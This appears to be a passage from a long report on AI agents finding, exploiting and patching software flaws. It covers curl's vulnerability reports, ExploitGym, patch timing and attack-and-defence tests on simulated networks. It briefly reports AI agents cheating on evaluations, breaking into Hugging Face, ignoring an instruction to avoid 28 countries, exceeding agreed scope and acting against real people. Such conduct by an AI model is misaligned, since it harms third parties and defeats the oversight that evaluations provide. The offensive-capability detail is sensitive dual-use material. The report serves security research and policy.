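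Handling the reports did not become less work as their quality improved. Stenberg counted seven reports, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, in one of his weekly messages, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Willison (2026), who quotes him in *The pressure*. A false report is often easy to dismiss, but a plausible one takes hours to investigate and may then require a fix, a public notice and a new release.

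Mythos Preview's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false alarms about documented behaviour. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that a single project could not settle the question. curl is also one of the most thoroughly examined programs of its kind, so a model would probably find more vulnerabilities elsewhere.

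A larger batch came in November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed patch that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

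Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but curl confirmed only 11% as vulnerabilities. The rate on Anthropic's dashboard is much higher, at 94.2%, mainly because the firms checked whether a bug existed, while curl assessed whether it endangered users. The comparison is rough, because OSS Scanner is a separate service and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

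The kinds of flaw also differ. About 70% of the CVE entries that Anthropic had published by November concern memory errors. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by then, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Years of fuzzing have probably removed many of curl's memory errors, leaving flaws that an agent has to find by reading the code. Those are harder for an agent to prove because they don't cause a crash that would confirm them.

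In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during 2026, but 81 had been confirmed by November. After each batch of fixes, researchers now run AI tools on the changes to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little longer to use a flaw before the fixed version comes out.

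Some of the flaws are serious. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project had brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one report. The flaw was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. He did not say how its finder had discovered it, but he wrote later that autumn that every report of the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. The maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July to recover from the workload.

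## From a known flaw to an exploit or a patch

The curl maintainers had to judge whether an attacker could exploit each reported bug. An attacker has to find out by building an exploit that works on somebody else's machine. Agents now do part of this work and also write patches, so attackers and defenders can start from the same bug and use the same kind of tool.

### What an exploit needs

An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to get the faulty code to run on input they choose. Somebody must open a malformed picture to trigger the image viewer's memory error, and the furniture shop's order form must be on a page that is open to the public. Many flaws are in functions that outsiders can't reach.

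The attacker then has to control what the error does. A crash shows only that the program wrote to the wrong place. Exploit developers turn the error into a capability, such as reading any part of the program's memory, and then use that to run their own commands.

Operating systems and browsers have protections that make it harder to turn a flaw into an exploit. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it. A sandbox limits what a program can access, so taking over the program doesn't give control of the machine. An attacker may need a second flaw to get past a protection.

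The exploit also has to work reliably on machines whose memory is arranged differently. If it succeeds one time in five, it may crash the service the other four times, and each crash can alert the owner. Some flaws require almost none of this work. An attacker might need only a browser to read a stranger's order at the furniture shop.

Agents do best when they can run the target, look inside it and restart it after each failure. They have more trouble adapting an exploit to a system they can't inspect. *php2shell* describes a test that the security firm Hacktron ran, and concerns two critical flaws that PHP's maintainers disclosed in October 2026. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 69% of websites whose server-side language is identifiable. A Hacktron researcher gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a realistic website. Claude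 Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. The openly published GLM 5.3 ran commands on its local copy but could not break into the remote target in more than 20 hours, and two other open models never completed the exploit's first step. A test on one target isn't enough to rank the models precisely, but the two that succeeded did far better than the three open models.

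Criminals have had trouble with the last steps too. In May 2026 Google described what it considered the first confirmed zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. The criminals intended it for mass use against a web-based administration tool, but errors in their implementation probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this stage, built from real vulnerabilities. Of its 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 concern the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The agent must turn that input into an exploit that runs commands with permissions it should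 not have.

Each target contains a newly generated secret that only such commands can read. The agent must submit this secret, but old software often has other flaws that are easier to exploit, so a second agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. The researchers compared two such judges with human labels on 58 successful attempts. One judge agreed with the humans on all 58 and the other on 56.

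The table gives results for one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the models' safeguards disabled. The researchers first ran the tasks with the targets' protections off, then repeated the solved tasks with those protections on.

| Model | Solved, protections off | Of these, Linux kernel | Still solved, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 21 |
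| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Standard protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. In one case, GPT-5.4 turned a crash that appeared only in a debugging version of V8 into a complete exploit for the normal version, but it could not do so with the protections on.

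Wang and colleagues consider kernel tasks the hardest because many programs share the kernel's memory, some flaws depend on timing the attacker can't fully control, and a crash gives little information about what went wrong. The two strongest models did about equally well on V8 and ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as much harder. Mythos Preview solved about 21% of the tasks in each group, while GPT-5.5 solved 14% of those on ordinary programs and 15% of those on V8.

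The strict scoring understates what an attacker could do, because a different flaw would suit an attacker just as well as the assigned one. Mythos Preview obtained the secret on 226 tasks, 69 of them through a different flaw. GPT-5.5 obtained it on 210 tasks, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent had noticed a more powerful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched for a new one.

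With six hours per task, Mythos Preview, the best model, was still adding exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. It produced 120 working exploits, so each one cost about $260, counting the money spent on failed attempts.

Scores have risen since. In June 2026 OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained for security work, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. OpenAI also reported 25.95% for plain GPT-5.5, almost double the 13.4% the same model scored in the original paper. Differences in time limits, budgets or instructions probably explain most of that gap, so scores from different testers are hard to compare.

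No model can be expected to reach 100%. Wang and colleagues did not have a known exploit for every task and warned that some flaws may be impossible to exploit. OpenAI later reported that, across many attempts, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The other 700 must therefore have been solved at least once, unless some of the answers came from cheating. Agents did try to cheat during these tests, which led them to break into Hugging Face. If all 198 tasks are impossible, the highest achievable score is 78% and GPT-5.5-Cyber solved about half of the solvable tasks, but some of the 198 may only be very hard.

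ExploitGym's targets are also old versions with known flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a test in which agents attack current, commonly used systems. Success rates remained low, but each success meant an agent had compromised software in everyday use.

### The race with the patch

Once a fix is public, attackers can use it to find the flaw, and the number of machines they can still exploit depends on how quickly people install the fix. If half of the remaining machines install it every 30 days, the share still open after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/30). That is 98% after one day, 85% after a week and 50% after 30 days. The furniture company, which had not installed a six-week-old fix, would be among the 38% still open.

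Under these assumptions, an early exploit can compromise more machines than a more reliable one that arrives later. An exploit that works on half of its targets and is ready on day 1 would succeed on 49% of all machines. One that works on 90% of its targets but takes until day 30 would succeed on 45%. Finishing in an hour instead of a day adds only about two percentage points, but defenders could use those hours to block an attack or take a service offline.

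In practice, patching is often slower than in this example. The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents, found that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that the credit-rating firm Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are already known to exploit. The next table applies the same formula to these medians.

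| Days after the patch | Half patched every 30 days | Every 43 days | Every 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% open | 98% open | 99% open |
| 7 | 85% | 89% | 95% |
| 30 | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| 90 | 13% | 23% | 49% |

Real networks don't follow such a smooth curve, because some organisations update within hours and others never do. Some are also getting faster. The security-testing company Synack found that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Those figures may not be typical, because companies that pay for continuous testing are probably more diligent than most.

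Estimates of the attackers' speed vary more. Mandiant found that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the patch. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, puts the mean time from discovery to exploitation at nearly a year in 2021 and just over a day in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. The tracker counts only flaws with publicly known exploitation, so it leaves out the many that nobody attacks. It also makes exploitation in recent years look faster, because a flaw published in 2026 can't yet have gone a year before its first exploitation, so the real fall is probably smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) still found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

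*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an investigation by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks. On 31 August 2026, one operator used a few hundred agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents built a test system, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and obtained a list of targets. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting with an empty workspace. When the full campaign began the next morning, it compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and GreyNoise eventually counted 395 in 48 countries. The agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

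Attackers may not have to wait for the fix. Details of the PHP flaws leaked early, and Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure and release. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a different flaw before its patch was public, although he knew only roughly what the flaw concerned. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but this secrecy offers less protection if attackers can find the flaw from a rumour.

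Developing an exploit quickly doesn't always lead to widespread damage. Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of mass break-ins through the PHP flaws by 26 October, despite millions of vulnerable servers and extensive scanning. The firm says this is because each target needs its own version of the exploit, and attackers also need a way to make money from a break-in without going to prison.

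### Agents that write patches

A repair agent, like an attacking one, can start with the code and an input that triggers the flaw. It looks for the cause, edits the code and runs the program on that input again. If the program now behaves correctly, the agent runs the project's ordinary tests to check that everything else still works.

A patch can pass these tests and still be wrong. A patch for the image viewer might reject only the file that caused the crash, so a slightly different file still triggers the error. That can be worse than no patch, because it shows attackers where to look while users believe they are safe. Another patch might refuse every large picture, which would stop the attack but make the viewer useless to photographers.

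*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) found that agents tend to make such shallow edits when they lack good evidence about where a bug originates. Human developers often do the same. The paper's agent, Kumushi, ranks the parts of the code most likely to contain the cause before a model writes the fix. On 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, it did much better than earlier specialised agents under automated tests, but only matched a leading commercial coding agent.

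Automated repair used to fail most of the time. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study in which the best tools produced testable patches for about 20% of real vulnerabilities. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything, so the tools correctly repaired roughly 9% of the vulnerabilities. The systems in DARPA's 2025 contest, by comparison, repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found.

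*PATCHEVAL* (2025) shows how much the choice of test affects the result. When given the location of each flaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 58 patches that stopped the exploit, but only 52 also passed the projects' functional tests. For GPT-4.1, the count fell from 51 to 43. Roughly one in ten of Gemini's apparent successes, and one in six of GPT-4.1's, would have damaged the software. Those models are now old, but newer evaluations still don't rely on automated tests alone. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Python programs, adds manual inspection to its exploit and functional tests.

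The largest published attempt at automated repair is OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how agents selected the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Within 12 hours they listed 2,308 possible bugs. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours, and another group built 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 separate vulnerabilities, at a cost of about $1,280 each. An attacker would need some access to the machine before using any of them.

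The pipeline also wrote a patch for each of the 948. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* quotes OpenAI's instructions to the model, which included checking the patch without running it, following the style of nearby code and looking for variants of the same flaw. The search for variants is meant to prevent the incomplete fixes described above. The kernel's maintainers still had to decide whether to accept the patches.

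People reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sent anything to those maintainers. This review was needed because 20 of the 200 successful exploits the agents claimed in an early run had used a different zero-day from the assigned one. A patch for the assigned flaw would have left that other route open. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. Patches also need careful review because a model can propose a harmful fix, as one did for curl.

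Reviewing patches takes much longer than generating them. If an expert needed two hours per patch, reviewing all 948 would take nearly 1,900 hours, about a year of full-time work. Ten days after the run began, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux and 43 more had fixes waiting, together 11% of the total. TechRadar suggests that some of the 61 were not new discoveries, so other people's reports may have led to some of these fixes.

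An accepted patch protects users only after they install it. Companies first test whether an update breaks their own systems, and they may have to schedule downtime or replace old software that depends on the faulty version. In Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026), Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's head of security, argues that faster patching will require better tools for infrastructure and development teams as well as for security staff.

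### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The strongest argument that attackers have the advantage rests on this delay. A defender has to repair every exposed machine, while an attacker needs only one that still has the flaw. Attackers can also better tolerate mistakes, since a failed exploit may cost only a few dollars in tokens, whereas a bad update can close the furniture shop for a day. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that conventional automated attacks repeat the same steps everywhere, so one patch or signature can stop them all. Agents can instead adapt to each target and pursue thousands at once.

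Patching quickly wouldn't necessarily remove this advantage. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network, even though nobody had built a way in for them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). He cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

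The strongest argument that defenders have the advantage is that they can act before attackers know of a flaw. A software maker has the source code and can search it before release, and one correct fix protects everyone who installs it. The maker can repair a suspicious bug without proving that it is exploitable, while an attacker has to complete every stage of exploit development. Protections can also stop exploits for flaws that nobody has found yet, as most of the protections in ExploitGym did.

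Defenders may also get the strongest models first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a programme that gives approved security teams access to models for finding flaws, testing exploits and checking patches, before attackers have similar tools at scale. The researcher who found the PHP flaws used GPT-5.6 Sol through this programme and worked with PHP's maintainers on the fix. Hacktron's test suggests that this head start is real, since none of the open models could adapt the exploit.

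The attack on the print-management software shows the limits of that head start. According to Ezra and Zhang, its operator used a cheap, openly published model, which was good enough to exploit flaws already public. Restricting the best models can delay attacks that require difficult new exploits, but it does little to protect an organisation that has not installed a recent fix.

Defenders therefore have the advantage when the software's maker both finds the flaw and delivers the update, as browser makers do automatically, while attackers have it when an organisation with little time or staff must install the update itself. If AI finds more flaws, those organisations could be worse off in the short run, because each published patch gives them another update to install and attackers another flaw to study.

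## How far agents get in simulated networks, with and without defenders

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine. At the furniture company, the customer records were two machines away, and the attacker needed stolen passwords and some searching to reach them. Researchers test whether an agent can complete such a sequence of steps on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks and defence.

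At the start of 2026, no model had finished either of the simulated networks that AISI used. By December, two models had finished a harder one in every completed run, but no security team was defending it. In the few experiments with active defenders, most of them AI agents, some attacks failed completely and others succeeded every time.

### How researchers build and score a range

A range is a set of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) with the accounts, files and services of a fictional organisation. Its designers usually place weaknesses so that each one leads to the next. Experts arrange AISI's ranges as chains of attack steps that start with the attacker already having access to the network. In a note in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, published by the US security company SpecterOps, AISI thanks the company for designing and building the ranges.

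Ranges test more than capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a small, self-contained system to find a hidden piece of text. On AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An agent that does well on these tasks can still fail on a range, where it must also choose which machine to try next and use login details it found hours earlier.

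The same attempt can score well or badly depending on what is measured. Suppose researchers turned the furniture company into a range with seven machines and six steps: find the order form, exploit it, gain higher permissions, reach the file server, log in as the bookkeeper and copy the records. An agent that reaches the file server but gets no further has completed four of the six steps (67%) and taken over two of the seven machines (29%), but has not completed the attack. AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that complete every step. Others count the machines taken over or the flags found, which are hidden pieces of text that prove an agent reached a given place.

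The harness also affects the score, so a range result describes a model together with its harness. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy, compared nine American and nine Chinese models that each issued one command at a time, with no supporting software. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores an intrusion by how many of seven stages a model completes, from the first scan to control of the whole network, with and without login details at the start. Only Claude Mythos reached the last stage. But the ranking no longer held once a cheap program was added, as the headline of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* indicates.

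Researchers also have to check how an agent succeeded, because it may have found a shortcut that would not exist in a real network. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a separate program accepts a claimed success only if evidence from the running machines supports it.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

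AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps (about 20 hours of expert work) grouped into nine milestones, the last of which is full control of the network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three full attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. That implies its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

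A month later AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the same period, finished it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three or fewer times in about 27% of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in about 26%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. Stronger evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished until the newer Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

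Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a plant. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), yet it went unsolved for longer than the 32-step range. One step can take hours of work, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, before the industrial part, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

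### Cyber time horizons

AISI's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Two ranges are too few to calculate it, so AISI uses a separate collection of short, self-contained tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 95% of attempts at tasks that take an expert ten minutes, 80% at tasks that take an expert half an hour, and 40% at tasks that take an expert four hours. Its horizon at 80% reliability is half an hour. To estimate the uncertainty, AISI repeats the calculation 1,000 times, each time with a random selection of tasks and runs, and looks at how much the results vary.

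The trend is an exponential curve fitted to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, the slower estimate, a doubling every 8 months, would give 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. The faster estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, would give 94 minutes after one year and more than nine hours after two. AISI treats its curve as a description of past results and warns against using it as a forecast.

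The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which correspond to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. The estimate is also similar to the rate for software engineering. AISI used results from METR, a non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI models on software tasks, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period.

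Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a single jump or the start of faster growth, partly because its test set had few long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. If a model hardly ever fails, its success rate doesn't drop to 80% at any task length tested, so the data put a lower limit on its time horizon but barely constrain the upper limit.

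The human times are least certain for these same six tasks, because AISI had timed only a few people on them. Another expert might be much faster or slower.

A long horizon also doesn't mean a model can carry out an intrusion of that length. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites, one system at a time. An eight-hour task might consist entirely of working out how one program works, with no network to cross and nobody who might detect the model.

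### A hardened network with no security team

AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for triggering alerts. AISI said it would build hardened and defended ranges, with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

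Zero Energy partly fulfils that promise. It is the hardened network that two OpenAI models took over in the tests AISI reported on 1 December 2026. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with a network divided into corporate, management and research areas. Its designers encrypted or signed the internal traffic, gave the administrators a dedicated workstation and installed endpoint protection on each machine. The attacker's goal was to obtain the stored password data of the research area's main administrator. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to that data, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

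The table combines figures from Help Net Security with the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

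These results are too consistent for luck to matter much, unlike those on The Last Ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 70%, it would succeed in all 12 runs only about 1.4% of the time. AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The agents formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

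The models started from a better position than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly, though still without a password. The runs therefore show what an agent can do once it is inside such a network, and they are weak evidence that it could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Other conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the machines lacked fixes released from September 2026 onwards, and a Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. Agents had no internet access during the runs. AISI had deliberately allowed it in an earlier exercise, and agents took action against real people and organisations.

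Most companies also have cloud services, old software and employees who make mistakes, which could give an attacker more ways in. Zero Energy had none of these. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves.

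The largest gap concerns detection. Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically, but no analyst or AI system was there to investigate its alerts and disconnect a machine. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a twentieth of the 14 days that the median victim in Mandiant's data took to discover an intrusion. An agent that had to stay hidden might need longer.

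A separate test suggests that the newer models have improved much more at attacking than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on groups of short challenges. The success rate rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% on evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because the two organisations tested different systems and each used its own definition of "hardened".

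AISI does not appear to have published results from a range with live incident response by the time it presented Zero Energy. In late November, the list of posts on its website included no mention of a test with active defenders.

Models without a provider's safeguards may soon reach a similar level. AISI found in mid-2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months during most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027.

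### AI agents as defenders

The most direct evidence on active defence comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Spanish security company Alias Robotics. They first ran an attacking agent on ranges where nothing responded to it, then repeated some of the attacks with a second agent defending. The defender could tighten the machines' settings, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

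Without a defender, the agent's success rate ranged from 41% to 100%. The low figure comes from MHBench, an open collection of simulated networks, where the agent captured 67 of 164 flags. It solved all the small and medium networks, so its failures were all on the large ones. On a 15-machine network from the training company Hack The Box, it captured 52% of the flags, and on another Hack The Box lab it found all five flags in 77 minutes. It also took control of every professional range it tried. The company CYBER RANGES had built these ranges for military and corporate training.

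With a defender, success fell to between 0% and 55%.

| Network | Attacker alone | With Claude Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military range | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company range | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

The paper's summary gives ranges of 41–100% without a defender and 0–55% with one, but these come from different sets of tests. The 41% covers eight MHBench networks, including large ones that the attacker could not solve even when unopposed. The defended MHBench tests in the table used networks where the attacker had captured everything when unopposed. The rows of the table therefore show the defender's effect better than a comparison of the two ranges.

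The MHBench results also show the best case for the defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried up to three arrangements: a single defender at a bottleneck in the network, a defender on every machine, and one defender with administrator access to all of them. The zeros are the results for the most effective arrangement. The defender also had to hold out for only 60 minutes, because each MHBench attack ended then.

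Tests of a second defending model show that early detection can do little to limit an attack. Alias2-mini is a smaller model that Alias Robotics designed for organisations that can't send their data to an outside provider. On MHBench it stopped as many flag captures as Opus 4.6 and finished its first round of hardening faster. On the company range it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that the larger model left in place. But it did not change the compromised passwords, and it locked itself out of systems it was supposed to protect. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

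That last result, 85% of the machines, is well outside the 0–55% range in the paper's summary, which fits only the stronger defender. The furniture company had similar trouble on Tuesday night because an analyst dismissed a correct alert, whereas this defender recognised the attack but failed to contain it.

The researchers had a commercial interest in some of these findings, since Alias Robotics supplies alias2-mini and employees of CYBER RANGES co-wrote the paper, but they did publish the smaller model's failure. They also reported that some agents went beyond the agreed scope or retrieved published solutions, so a few of the attackers' scores may overstate their skill.

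### Twenty runs on two networks

*Synthetic APTs*, a June 2026 follow-up by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, found a much sharper division. It used two simulated networks from CYBER RANGES, one corporate and one military. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all 20 runs and was told to imitate one of five known state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini.

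The defender entered the network 30 minutes before the attacker and used the time to change passwords, tighten firewall rules and review each service's settings. It then monitored alerts and login records. When it found signs of an intruder, it could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each run lasted about six hours, including the head start.

The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs, taking control of between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten runs ended with a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the choice of hacking group nor the choice of defending model changed the outcome.

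A run counted as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the network's central accounts or spread to at least three machines. A defence succeeded if the attacker held no more than one machine and could not spread further. A defender that lost 2 machines and one that lost 12 both counted as defeated, though a real company might recover from the first loss in a day and need a month to rebuild after the second.

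The result depended entirely on the network, so it is hard to credit the defenders with their successes on the military one. That network was much harder to attack even without defenders. In an earlier test, an unopposed agent needed about 48 hours in total to take it over and only 4 hours to take over the company network. The attacker in the June study had five and a half hours. If the military network was the 16-machine one from the first study, an unopposed attacker working at an even pace would have taken over about two machines in that time. The defenders may have prevented those losses, or the attacker may have been slow.

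Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the attackers. On the military network, the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating scans well before the end. That is a reasonable sign of a stalemate, but an agent that loops for an hour sometimes recovers when its operator restarts it with a fresh context. The clearest test would be to run the same attack for the same five and a half hours without a defender and count the machines compromised.

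In the June study, the company network's defenders lost every time, despite a head start and good access to alerts. In the first study, Opus 4.6 had slowed the attacker there and reduced its gains by almost half. Both results could hold if a defender can limit the damage without preventing a compromise, but the June study recorded only pass or fail, so it can't show that. It also summarizes the earlier work incorrectly. It says attacker success fell *by* 0–55%, while the original paper says it fell *to* 0–55%, which is a much larger drop.

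Neither study shows that attackers have a general advantage when both sides use similar models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which agents attacked and defended at the same time, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides. But such contests use small, simple networks. On a company network, the defender has to protect every machine while keeping the business running, whereas defenders in the ranges faced no penalty for interrupting work.

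### Automatic defences and warning signs

Most companies do not yet use an AI agent to defend their network, but many have automatic security products. Liu and colleagues included such products in some of their eight simulated company networks, along with honeypots and sometimes a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour. GPT-5.5, the best of the six systems they tested, completed 31.7% of the tasks that followed the initial break-in. When given the network's layout and hints about its vulnerabilities, it completed 46.3%.

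The agents sometimes got past the defences on individual machines, but the honeypots and warnings they triggered would often have given a defender usable evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems are not yet reliable attackers from start to finish. Their tests predate the Astra models, which may be reliable attackers, at least on a network where nobody responds.

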